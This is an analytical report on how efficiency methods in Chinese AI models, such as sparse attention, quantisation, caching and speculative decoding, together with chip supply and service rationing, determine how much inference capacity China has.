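In a text of a million tokens, the layer uses 512 of 250,000 merged entries. Most of the other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. At this length, V4 Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 7% as much KV cache. The larger V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic and 10% as much cache as V3.2.

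V4.1 Flash reduces the cache further by sharing it between layers. Only four of its 40 layers produce a cache that covers the whole text. Three of them store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. At 356 bytes each, that is 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4 Flash needs and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed.

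This saving matters a great deal for agents. The median request on Ant Group's agent platform had about 70,000 tokens of input, which would take up 62 MB in V4.1 Flash and 27 GB at the first model's rate. Eight H20s holding a four-bit copy of V4.1 Flash would have room for about 7,900 such conversations with the new cache and 18 with the old one. Arithmetic or bandwidth would limit the service long before 7,900 conversations, so memory for conversations would no longer be the main constraint.

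The next table estimates how many billions of operations V4.1 Flash performs to generate each token, based on the dimensions in DeepSeek's report. It compares the model with a hypothetical version in which every layer attends to the whole text.

| Length of the text so far | With sparse attention | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 35 | 48 | 1.4 |
| 70,000 tokens | 37 | 299 | 8 |
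| 1,000,000 tokens | 56 | 3,834 | 68 |

Sparse attention saves little computation in a short chat, where most of the computation comes from the model's parameters, but it reduces the computation for a long agent session many times over. At a million tokens, most of the remaining attention computation comes from the indexer, which still scans the whole text. The indexer uses four-bit numbers, and DeepSeek counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. By that measure, lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation per token by only a quarter.

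The indexer can also miss a passage that matters. DeepSeek reports no systematic loss of quality in its own tests but acknowledges that selection errors may reduce quality in cases it hasn't tested. On LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, the base version of V4.1 Flash scores 45.2, against 51.5 for V4 Pro. V4 Pro also uses sparse attention, so the gap may be due more to model size than to selection errors.

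### Lower-precision numbers

Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits. An operator would need at least 12 H20s to hold the 552 billion parameters of V4.1 Flash at 16 bits per parameter (1,104 GB), six at eight bits (552 GB) and three at four bits (276 GB). Storing them with fewer bits also reduces the bandwidth needed to fetch them, which speeds up decode.

Storing a model's experts in four-bit numbers doesn't always speed up the arithmetic. On the hardware available when DeepSeek wrote its V4 report, multiplying a four-bit number by an eight-bit one was no faster than multiplying two eight-bit numbers, though DeepSeek thought future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. For now, four-bit experts mainly save memory and bandwidth, the resources that Huawei's chips lack most.

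Rounding loses information, so DeepSeek simulates it during training and the model learns to tolerate it. V4.1 Flash stores its main KV cache in four bits, which DeepSeek says harms quality only marginally, but keeps the cache for the latest 128 tokens in eight bits because rounding damages it more. Each halving also saves less than the one before, and a developer that has gone from 16 bits to four can't make another fourfold saving by rounding further.

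V4.1 Flash stores another 196 billion parameters outside the chip's memory, in a lookup table for sequences of two to four tokens. The text itself determines which entries the model will need, so the server can fetch them from its ordinary memory before the chip needs them. The table adds knowledge to the model without using more HBM.

### Prompt caching and speculative decoding

Prompt caching saves more computation the longer the operator can keep each KV cache. DeepSeek stores the main cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. V4.1 Flash needs an eighth of the storage that V4 Flash does, partly because it no longer saves the detailed cache for the latest tokens to those drives. If that part is missing when a user returns, the model reprocesses 128 tokens to rebuild an approximate version, since an exact one would require reprocessing 5,120.

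Caching replaces work on scarce AI chips with storage on drives, which the controls on AI chips and HBM don't cover. But it helps only when text repeats, so it saves almost no computing on a new question to a chatbot.

Speculative decoding saves bandwidth during decode. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. One fetch of the parameters can then produce several tokens. If each guess has a probability p of being right and the draft model makes k guesses, then:

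average tokens per pass = (1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

V4.1 Flash uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses five tokens at a time and the main model checks them. As an illustration, if each guess had an 80% chance of being right, each pass of the main model would yield an average of 3.7 tokens. At 50%, it would yield 2.0. Checking wrong guesses wastes arithmetic, which matters little when the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle but more when the chip is already serving a large batch. DeepSeek's software therefore adjusts how many guesses it checks to the load on the system. Speculative decoding probably saves least in the busiest hours, when a service most needs capacity.

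### Savings on one agent request

The table applies some of these methods to the same median request on Ant's platform, as if V4.1 Flash had served it. It counts only the arithmetic for the parameters, not attention.

| Method added at each step | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Dense model with 552 billion parameters | 77,500 |
| Mixture of experts, 16 billion active | 2,250 |
| Input tokens skip the second half of the model | 1,130 |
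| Cache covers 98.1% of the input | 27 |

The first step exaggerates the gain, because a dense model could match V4.1 Flash with far fewer than 552 billion parameters. The last step is a real reduction of about 41-fold, but most Chinese services probably get a smaller one. If the cache covered only 50% of the input, a share within the range Guo and colleagues found at Alibaba, the request would need about 570 trillion operations, roughly 20 times as many as on Ant's platform. How people use AI can therefore affect the need for chips as much as model design does.

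### Two uses of distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can save chips in two ways. In the first, a developer trains a small model to imitate larger or more specialised models of its own. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in a single model. For V4.1 Flash it used more than 40 teacher models. The student model generates an answer and is trained to match the probabilities the teachers assign to each possible next token. The developer then serves users with only the student, which needs fairly little computing power.

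In the second, a Chinese developer trains on the answers of an American model. This can make the Chinese model more capable, but it doesn't change the computing needed per token, which depends on the model's size and design. This training saves chips only indirectly, if a small model becomes good enough for work that used to need a large one.

DeepSeek's method for the last stage of training needs the teacher model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. American companies don't provide these through their public services, so DeepSeek could almost certainly run the teachers for that stage itself. This doesn't show where the data for earlier stages came from. Wherever that data came from, restricting access to American models would affect how good the next Chinese model is more than how many users an existing one can serve.

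### What small models can do and what they cost

DeepSeek's tests compare its models with Kimi K3 and with Claude Opus 5 from the American company Anthropic. The scores are percentages, and every model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | V4 Flash | V4.1 Flash | V4 Pro | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 54.4 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
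| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 37.7 | 54.8 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89.9 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Expert technical tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 7.0 | 31.2 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |

V4.1 Flash seems good enough for ordinary coding and office work, where it beats both larger Chinese models. It is much weaker than Opus 5 on technical tasks that need expert knowledge. Small models are also worse at factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests this, the base version of V4.1 Flash scores 42%, against 55% for V4 Pro and 30% for V4 Flash. An operator can partly compensate by connecting the model to a search engine, but the search results give the model more tokens to process.

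DeepSeek claims that V4.1 Flash can complete more than 95% of real-world tasks, but doesn't explain in its report how it measured this. The model's narrow lead over Opus 5 in software engineering depends on the agent program used. V4.1 Flash scores 74.2% with one program and between 65.5% and 72.6% with the others that DeepSeek tried. These differences are too small to explain the gain over V4 Flash.

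A small model can also cancel out the computing it saves by writing more tokens. V4 Flash comes close to V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when it can use more tokens for thinking. In V4.1 Flash, users can set the effort on a scale up to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 increases average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but the model writes roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 achieve most of the highest accuracy with less than half the tokens used at 100. A service short of chips could therefore save a lot of computing by lowering the default effort, and many users might not notice.

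V4 Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4 Flash, and DeepSeek charges about three times as much for it. At peak hours, a million output tokens cost $3.96 on V4 Pro and $1.32 on V4 Flash. DeepSeek also lets a customer run 2,500 requests at once on V4 Flash but only 500 on V4 Pro, which suggests that capacity for the larger model is scarcer.

Prices are a poor measure of efficiency because they can change much faster than the models do. The standard rate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro was $3.48 per million output tokens, and a 75% discount cut it to $0.87, according to CloudZero, a cloud-cost tracking company. DeepSeek made the cut permanent on 22 May 2026, according to karozieminski's timeline in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*. By August, the peak price was above the original rate. An efficient design lets a company charge less, but its prices also depend on demand and the supply of chips.

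### Sharing chips among rarely used models

Operators can also save chips by scheduling them better. A cloud company that offers hundreds of models has to keep some chips ready for each one, even if requests are rare. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, studied 779 models on Alibaba's cloud, which ran on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of models received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs.

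The obvious solution is to let several models share a GPU, but a GPU's memory holds only two or three typical ones. An operator can instead load each model when a request arrives and swap it out after the answer. This works less well than one might expect, because answers take a long time to write. If M models each receive λ requests a second and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of models in use at any moment is:

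M × (1 − e^(−λT))

On Alibaba's platform, each rarely used model received one request about every 27 seconds and took 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 such models, about 47 would be busy at any moment, so the operator would still need a GPU for every two models.

Aegaeon, a system Alibaba built with researchers at Peking University, switches models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model, moves its KV cache to the server's ordinary memory, loads another model and starts on the next request. It returns to the first model before the user has waited too long for more text. Xiang and colleagues cut the time lost in switching by up to 97%, to less than a second. In tests, one GPU could serve up to seven models.

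Alibaba tried Aegaeon on 47 models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The number of H20s used fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213, and average utilisation rose from 13–34% to 48%. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since said that it uses the core technology in its model marketplace.

The 82% saving doesn't apply to Alibaba's whole fleet, because popular models keep their GPUs busy and leave little idle time to share. If Alibaba achieved the same saving on all the rarely used models in the study, it would free about 14.5% of its GPUs. The fleet could then do 17% more work, which would cover less than four weeks of growth for a service whose use rises tenfold a year.

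Part of the saving may also come from the large number of GPUs Alibaba had previously given these models. One copy of each would have fitted on 104 GPUs, so most of the original 1,192 were probably spares for breakdowns and sudden bursts of demand. With Aegaeon, 47 models can share one reserve. A company that had kept fewer spares would save less. The method also requires users to tolerate some delay. The main tests allowed ten seconds for the first token, and with a limit of two seconds, Aegaeon did no better than keeping two models on each GPU.

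### Larger flagship models

Efficient designs reduce the computing needed for a given level of quality, but developers keep making their best models larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.7 times as many parameters as Kimi K2 from 2025 and uses 3.2 times as many for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of K3's release because it was running out of capacity.

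In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it, so long conversations need much less memory than in a standard model of the same size. But every token still passes through 104 billion parameters, more than six times as many as V4.1 Flash uses in decode.

Even the small models are growing. V4.1 Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Flash and uses 23% more of them for each token it writes, although it uses 38% fewer for each token it reads. Each new generation might therefore give users better answers while the operator still needs as many chips as before.

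Even as flagship models grow, a company can still serve everyday use by sending routine questions to a small model and reserving the flagship for hard ones. V4.1 Flash shows that a small model can overtake an older flagship on practical work within months. Competition makes this approach harder, because a service that gives most of its users the small model may lose them to a rival that offers the large one.

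### American companies can use the same methods

DeepSeek publishes its models, much of its software and detailed explanations of how they work, so American companies can adopt whatever is useful. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, quotes a research leader at OpenAI who said one of DeepSeek's training methods had greatly sped up work at most American laboratories. It also cites an American investor who said many American start-ups build on Chinese open-weight models.

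If models in both countries become four times as efficient, the United States keeps the same relative advantage in computing power. That advantage matters in a race to train the best model or run the most AI researchers, but it matters much less to a hospital in Chengdu that wants to summarise patient records. The hospital needs only enough capacity for its own work, and a fourfold saving lets Chinese chips that served one such hospital serve four, whatever happens in the United States.

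Hugging Face thinks the shortage of chips probably encouraged Chinese developers to find these savings. If so, the controls have partly offset their own effect. But DeepSeek's V4.1 report gives long agent sessions and the cost of serving them as the reason for its smaller caches, and American companies face the same costs. Leading American laboratories don't publish their designs, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese models are more efficient or only better documented.

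These methods also have to work on the chips that China can make. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released versions of its main efficiency software for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

### Do cheaper tokens increase total use?

When each token needs less computing power, companies can charge less and customers may use more tokens. Economists call this a rebound. Its size depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose the computing cost per token falls to a fraction c of its old level, prices fall in proportion, and the price elasticity is e, so that tokens used rise by a factor of c^(−e). The need for chips then changes by a factor of:

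c^(1 − e)

The table shows what would happen if the cost fell to a quarter.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | half as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | the same number |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | twice as many |

The rise of agents suggests that demand is quite elastic. A coding task that rereads its history 40 times would have made little sense at the token prices of a few years ago. Developers also spend the savings on methods that use more computing, such as teams of agents, which run several copies of a model at once. In DeepSeek's tests on large programming projects with an eight-hour limit, teams of V4.1 Flash agents succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for a single agent.

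There is little direct evidence on how much Chinese price cuts have raised total computing use. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek set off a price war in 2024 by cutting its prices to a thirtieth of OpenAI's. It cut them again, by more than half, with a later model in 2025. Token use rose enormously over this period. But models also improved, free chatbots spread and the government promoted AI, so demand would have grown even at constant prices.

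The cut to V4 Pro's price in May 2026 would make a better test, because the price fell by 75% without a new model. National token use rose sharply that spring, but the agent OpenClaw also became popular then, and the coverage of the national count may have changed. DeepSeek's own traffic before and after the cut, and after the price rise in August, would be much more informative.

Total use of computing power has clearly grown despite the savings, with companies putting nearly three times as much capacity to work as a year earlier. If Doubao's tenfold growth in tokens in the year to June 2026 is typical and inference kept the same share of China's AI computing capacity, each token took about 72% less capacity than a year earlier. Some of that drop probably came from agents rereading cached text, which takes little computing power to process, and from fuller use of existing chips.

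This kind of rebound doesn't cancel the benefit to users, because the extra tokens are extra use of AI. With a fixed number of chips, a fourfold saving allows four times as much use, even if every chip stays busy and the queue for new ones grows. Efficiency can therefore loosen the limit on everyday AI in China without making chips plentiful. Despite the savings in its latest models, DeepSeek still "cannot buy the compute it needs", according to Shan and Patel in October.

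## Can the available chips serve the demand?

China probably has enough AI chips to process 500 trillion tokens a day, the total reported for June 2026. By a middle estimate, this would take about 290,000 chips as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and China may have the equivalent of 2.8 million available for inference. Under plausible assumptions, the number needed ranges from about 60,000 to more than 2.5 million.

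### Two limits on a chip's output

During prefill, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2 × N operations to read a token, which gives:

input tokens per chip per day = 86,400 × P × u / (2 × N)

Here P is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is its utilisation and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose the model has 40 billion active parameters, a number between those of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A chip with a peak speed of one petaflop (1,000 trillion operations a second) and 40% utilisation would read 5,000 tokens a second, or about 430 million a day. If none of the 500 trillion tokens were cached, reading them would take about 1.2 million chips.

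Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950's speed on 8-bit numbers at one petaflop, about half that of an H100. According to Shan and Patel, the 950 comes in many variants, with different numbers of cores and types of memory stack, because only a fraction of the dies and stacks meet the full specification. TMTPost's *Hardware 5.7 times behind, only 2.7 times in tests*, a column on DeepSeek's test results, uses a lower speed of 804 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the figure of 1.2 million chips would rise to 1.4 million.

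The second limit applies to decode, where memory bandwidth sets the shortest possible time for each step:

time per step ≥ (W + b × K) / B

W is the number of bytes of weights (the model's parameters) that the chip reads, b is the number of conversations in the batch, K is the size of one conversation's KV cache, and B is the memory bandwidth.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash illustrates the formula. Its parameters take up 276 GB at four bits each, or 4.3 GB per chip when split across 64 Ascend 950DTs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, so a conversation of 130,000 tokens needs 116 MB, and 64 such conversations on one chip need 7.4 GB. A 950DT can read 4 TB a second from memory, so it needs at least 2.9 milliseconds to read its share of the parameters and the 64 caches. Without speculative decoding, each such read produces one token per conversation, so the chip could generate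 at most 22,000 tokens a second.

In DeepSeek's own test at this batch size, each chip generated only about 8,400 tokens a second, according to values TMTPost's columnist read off a chart. The time spent on arithmetic probably explains most of the difference. The test used speculative decoding with three guesses per step, so the chip processed four tokens per conversation at each step, or 256 in total. The arithmetic for those tokens takes about 20 milliseconds at 40% utilisation. If each guess was right 75% of the time, a step would produce 2.7 tokens per conversation, and each step would last about 21 milliseconds at 8,400 tokens a second. Memory bandwidth is a tighter limit for models with larger caches and for services with smaller batches.

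### From tokens to chips

Both stages fit into one formula for the number of chips a country needs:

chips = k × T × [(1 − s) × (1 − h) / R + s / D]

T is the total number of tokens a day, s is the share that the model writes, and h is the share of input already in the cache. R and D are the numbers of tokens one chip can read and write in a day, and k is the ratio of peak load to average load.

For the model with 40 billion active parameters, R is 430 million. The estimate uses a D of 173 million tokens a day, or 2,000 a second, which is close to what DeepSeek and Huawei measured in 2025 on models of similar size. The table adds the other assumptions one at a time.

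| Assumption added at each step | Chips needed for 500 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|
| All tokens are new input | 1,160,000 |
| The cache covers 90% of input | 116,000 |
| The model writes 2% of the tokens | 171,000 |
| The busiest period has 1.7 times the average load | 291,000 |
| The model has 100 billion active parameters instead of 40 billion | 728,000 |

The fourth row is the middle estimate. Its peak ratio comes from the traffic in *ROSE*, but its shares for cached input and output are guesses at national averages that nobody has published. Caches covered 98% of the median request on Ant Group's agent platform and between 35% and 55% of input at Alibaba. Output made up less than 1% of the tokens in Ant's median request, but it can exceed input when a chatbot gives long answers to short questions.

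The formula assumes that cached tokens add no load to the chips, so services with long conversations and older cache designs would need more chips than the table shows.

### What DeepSeek and Huawei measured in 2025

In early 2025 DeepSeek published traffic figures for one day of use of its V3 and R1 models, which each have 37 billion active parameters. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that each node, a server with eight H800s, processed 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill or generated 14,800 output tokens a second during decode.

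Dividing the day's tokens by these speeds gives about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, or roughly 1,800 H800s. Each chip handled about 430 million tokens a day, which matches the figure from the prefill formula by coincidence. The H800 is twice as fast as the chip in the formula and could skip more than half of its input. These advantages were offset because DeepSeek's models also generated one token for every 3.6 input tokens, which took up more than half of the chips.

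Huawei tested R1 the same year on its CloudMatrix384, a supernode of 384 Ascend 910Cs. Each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second during prefill or generated 1,943 a second during decode. The table compares both sets of results with DeepSeek's figures for V4.1 Flash in December 2026.

| | DeepSeek, early 2025 | Huawei, 2025 | DeepSeek, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | H800 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
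| Active parameters in prefill | 37 billion | 37 billion | 8 billion |
| New input tokens per second, per prefill chip | 4,000 | 6,700 | 26,000 |
| Share of peak arithmetic speed | 15% | 33% | 42% |
| Output tokens per second, per decode chip | 1,850 | 1,940 | about 8,400 |

Utilisation in the prefill formula means the share of peak speed, so 40% is realistic for a well-tuned service at full load. The H800 figure is lower partly because it averages a whole day of live traffic, including quiet hours. A company with less capable engineers than DeepSeek's might also achieve utilisation closer to 15% than 40%.

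### DeepSeek's Ascend service on 1 December 2026

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, along with figures from its live service. Its announcement, carried in TMTPost's *DeepSeek open-sources production-grade Ascend inference code*, gave a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and an output speed of 138 tokens a second for each user. In early 2025, its users received 20 to 22 tokens a second. The average request had 98,440 input tokens, and the cache covered 97.2% of them, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek open-sources Huawei Ascend inference code* (2026). At full load, each prefill card read 26,030 new tokens a second, or 929,600 including cached tokens.

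DeepSeek also put revenue at 117.9 yuan per card per hour, which makes it possible to check the other figures. New input costs 1 yuan per million tokens off-peak and cached input 0.02 yuan, as Da G (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Ascend code, with 118 yuan per card per hour*, noted. Output costs four times as much as new input, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Suppose the average answer has 400 tokens:

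1. The average request brings in about 0.0063 yuan, a quarter of it from output.
2. It takes 0.106 seconds of one card's time for prefill and 0.048 seconds for decode.
3. At the 80% load that DeepSeek assumed, a card handles about 18,800 requests an hour.
4. Revenue is then about 118 yuan an hour, which matches DeepSeek's figure.

Answers of 200 tokens would give 122 yuan, and answers of 1,000 tokens would give 111 yuan. The published speeds and revenue are therefore consistent, but they are weak evidence of how long the answers were. Da G attributed 59% of revenue to new input and 41% to cached input, leaving out income from output.

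At this rate each card processes about 44 billion tokens a day, so 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 11,000 cards, compared with 1.2 million in the first estimate, which assumed no caching. V4.1 Flash uses a fifth as many active parameters in prefill as the model in that estimate, and caching cuts the tokens it has to read by a factor of 36. Decode and spare capacity require additional cards, which offsets part of these savings.

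Most of those 44 billion tokens were repeated input. Counting only new input and output, a card handled about 1.4 billion tokens a day. That is about six times the 240 million an H800 handled in early 2025, although the card has half the H800's arithmetic speed.

According to Bu's *DeepSeek fully open-sources its inference framework*, DeepSeek reported in October that one cluster processed 155 trillion tokens a day and earned $38 per card per hour at off-peak prices. If its requests resembled those in December, the cluster had only about 1,600 cards. Its traffic equalled almost a third of the national total reported for June, although some of DeepSeek's users are abroad.

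### What a two-hour sample can show

The December figures cover one model on one type of machine between 16:00 and 18:00, within DeepSeek's peak hours. They are good evidence that Ascend chips can run a large public service with long inputs and fast answers. *DeepSeek reveals that Ascend earns 118 yuan per card per hour* (Zhao, 2026) reports that nine in ten requests received a first token within 459 milliseconds. Caixin's *DeepSeek open-sources production inference code for Huawei's Ascend platform* (2026) also reports that the system already carries a large volume of user traffic.

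The two-hour sample is too short to measure how often the chips fail or how much capacity is idle at night, and it doesn't indicate what share of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend chips. DeepSeek also chose which figures to publish, and it assumed the 80% load rather than measuring it.

Other companies may not match these results. The software is free to use, and TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that it also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But DeepSeek has withheld much of the code that manages its cache and balances load between machines, because that code depends heavily on the company's internal systems. The cache also needs a lot of hardware besides the chips. Bu estimates its storage at about 100 pebibytes and reports that DeepSeek keeps the KV cache for three days for agents and seven days for chatbots.

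The revenue figure suggests that price isn't what stops DeepSeek from buying more chips. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT would earn back its September price of just over 250,000 yuan in about three months. DeepSeek also has to pay for servers, electricity and staff, and the load falls at night, but a card that earned half as much would still pay for itself in about six months.

### The comparison with Nvidia

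DeepSeek compared the Ascend's 117.9 yuan with 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200 or the closely related GB200. DeepSeek's software lists "SM100" GPUs as its Nvidia requirement, and Zhao points out that SM100 is the code for those chips. Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek strikes at the core* (2026) reached the same conclusion and described the competing figures as public benchmark data. If that description is correct, DeepSeek compared a live service with a benchmark.

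The 950DT earns 37% as much as the competitor, although it has 18% of the B200's arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers. TMTPost's columnist found a similar ratio, between 36.5% and 37.6%, for prefill in DeepSeek's charts. For decode, the ratio depends on how many conversations each card serves at once.

| Conversations per card | 950DT, output tokens per second | B200, output tokens per second | 950DT as a share of B200 |
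|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Eight conversations are too few to keep either chip busy, so the B200's extra speed hardly matters. As the batch grows, the B200 can use more of its arithmetic speed and bandwidth. The column estimates that DeepSeek's live service runs about 64 conversations per card, because at that level each user in the test got about 130 tokens a second, close to the 138 DeepSeek reported.

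These results mean that H100-equivalents understate how much inference Ascend chips can do, at least on V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's engineers have put unusual effort into making this model run well on this chip, so other models may not run as well.

### How many chips are left after training

ChinaTalk estimated the computing power available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. There is no public figure for the share used for training. If training takes half, 1.4 million H100-equivalents remain. Counting each as two one-petaflop chips, they have the arithmetic speed of about 2.8 million such chips, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

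The middle estimate of 291,000 chips would use about a tenth of that. Demand would still fit if training took 80% of the total, leaving the equivalent of 1.1 million chips. It would also fit if Chinese companies lost all the capacity they rent abroad, which the Institute for Progress put at 23% of China's computing power in 2026. Demand would come close to the whole supply only if most requests went to very large models and caches covered little of the input. With 100 billion active parameters and a cache share of 50%, demand would reach 2.7 million chips.

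These figures could be roughly right even though Chinese companies report shortages, partly because a national total treats all chips as one pool. Moonshot can't serve its customers on ByteDance's idle GPUs, and chips in a warehouse or running a video app's recommendations serve no chatbot users. The chips also differ in what they can run. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) notes that H20s remain widely deployed, although they lack the memory, speed and built-in 4-bit arithmetic that suit a model of 1.6 trillion parameters.

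The formula also covers only language models. Generating images and video uses different methods, and a token of video may need far more computing than a token of text. If much of the growth in national token use came from video, the estimate of 291,000 chips could be far too low.

Growth in token use matters even more. If token use rises tenfold in a year with the same models and mix of requests, the middle estimate of demand reaches 2.9 million chips, slightly more than the supply left after training. A company that expects this growth will look short of chips today because it has to order them months before it needs them.

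### AI for 600 million workers

The computing needed for wide adoption of AI could vary greatly, depending on how much each person uses it. Suppose 600 million people, most of China's workforce, use AI every day. With 1 million tokens a day, each worker could get about 1,400 short chat answers, or have an agent do two-thirds of a 40-step coding task like the one described earlier. With 10 million, the agent could complete about six such tasks.

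The table shows how many one-petaflop chips each case needs, with peak load at 1.7 times the average. In the first row, all workers use V4.1 Flash with the same mix of requests as DeepSeek's users on 1 December. In the other rows, the model writes 2% of the tokens.

| Type of use | 1 million tokens per worker (600 trillion a day) | 10 million tokens per worker (6,000 trillion a day) |
|---|---|---|
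| V4.1 Flash as on 1 December | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| 16 billion active parameters, 97% cached | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| 40 billion active parameters, 90% cached | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| 100 billion active parameters, 50% cached | 3.2 million | 32 million |

With 2.8 million chips for inference, China could give every worker 1 million tokens a day in all but the last case. It could provide 10 million only with small models and a high cache share. In the most favourable case, 180,000 cards would be enough, fewer than the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimated Huawei would produce in 2026. Many of the 950DTs may not be in service until 2027.

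Office work would probably raise these numbers, because most people work during the same hours. If all use were spread evenly over an eight-hour workday, the peak would be three times the average and every figure in the table would rise by about three-quarters. Agents that work overnight would reduce the peak.

The number of tokens per worker makes the largest difference between the scenarios. For a fixed number of tokens, the share of cached input matters most. The next table shows this by changing one assumption at a time from the middle estimate of 291,000 chips for 500 trillion tokens.

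| Assumption | Range | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of input in the cache | 97% to 50% | 156,000 to 1,060,000 |
| Active parameters | 16 billion to 100 billion | 116,000 to 728,000 |
| Share of tokens that the model writes | 0.4% to 20% | 216,000 to 1,140,000 |
| Peak load compared with the average | 1.3 to 3 times | 223,000 to 514,000 |
| Utilisation during prefill | 42% to 15% | 282,000 to 613,000 |

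As agents run for longer, they tend to use more tokens and have a larger share of them cached. If a worker's agent reads 10 million tokens a day and 97% of them are cached, the chips have to process 300,000 new tokens. That is fewer than the 500,000 for a worker who uses 1 million tokens a day with half of them cached.

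## How have Chinese AI services rationed access?

Chinese AI companies have limited access to their services since at least 2024. They have halted sales of paid plans, capped heavy users' usage, made customers wait and raised prices. Most of these limits have fallen on paying subscribers, developers and businesses, especially those running coding agents. There is much less evidence of limits on free chatbots such as Doubao.

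| Date | Company | Measure | Form | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Moonshot | Sold faster responses | Price, delay | Consumers |
| June 2024 | Kuaishou | Capped the number of testers of a video model | Refusal | Consumers |
| June 2024 | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance | Told heavy users to wait in line | Delay | Companies |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek | Stopped selling API credit | Refusal | Developers |
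| January 2026 | Zhipu | Cut daily sales of its coding plan | Refusal | Developers |
| Early 2026 | Moonshot | Tightened API quotas | Refusal | Developers, companies |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Suspended new subscriptions and kept its best model for higher plans | Refusal, weaker model | Consumers, developers |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek | Raised prices, most of all at peak hours | Price | Developers, companies |
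| October 2026 | Moonshot | Limited request rates on a new model | Refusal | Paying subscribers |

### Early cases in 2024 and 2025

Moonshot began charging for priority in May 2024. The Star's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Chatbot, China’s answer to ChatGPT, offers premium service* (2024) lists six options, from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year. Selling priority adds no capacity, so when all the chips are busy, serving one user sooner makes others wait longer.

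By June several companies were short of capacity, according to a report by The Information summarised in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). Moonshot warned Kimi users that computing power might run short at peak hours. The video platform Kuaishou limited the number of people who could test Kling, its video-generation model. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line. The evidence is second-hand, and it is unclear how long the waits lasted. ByteDance declined to comment on what it called "market rumors", and the other four companies didn't respond to questions.

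DeepSeek stopped selling API credit in early February 2025 because it lacked capacity, after its R1 model had become popular around the world in January. Customers could still spend credit they had already bought. Sales resumed in late February after nearly three weeks, but a DeepSeek representative told customers in a WeChat group that servers would remain constrained during the daytime, The Japan Times (2025) reported. While sales were halted, DeepSeek's free chatbot also often answered users with a message that the server was busy.

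### Coding plans and API quotas in early 2026

In 2026 the limits shifted towards coding agents. Many companies sell these through a coding plan, a monthly subscription with an allowance of model use. In January Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, announced that it would cut daily sales of its GLM coding plan to a fifth of their previous level. It said a surge of users had slowed the service on weekday afternoons. About three weeks later, in February, it released a stronger model and raised the plan's price for new customers by at least 30%.

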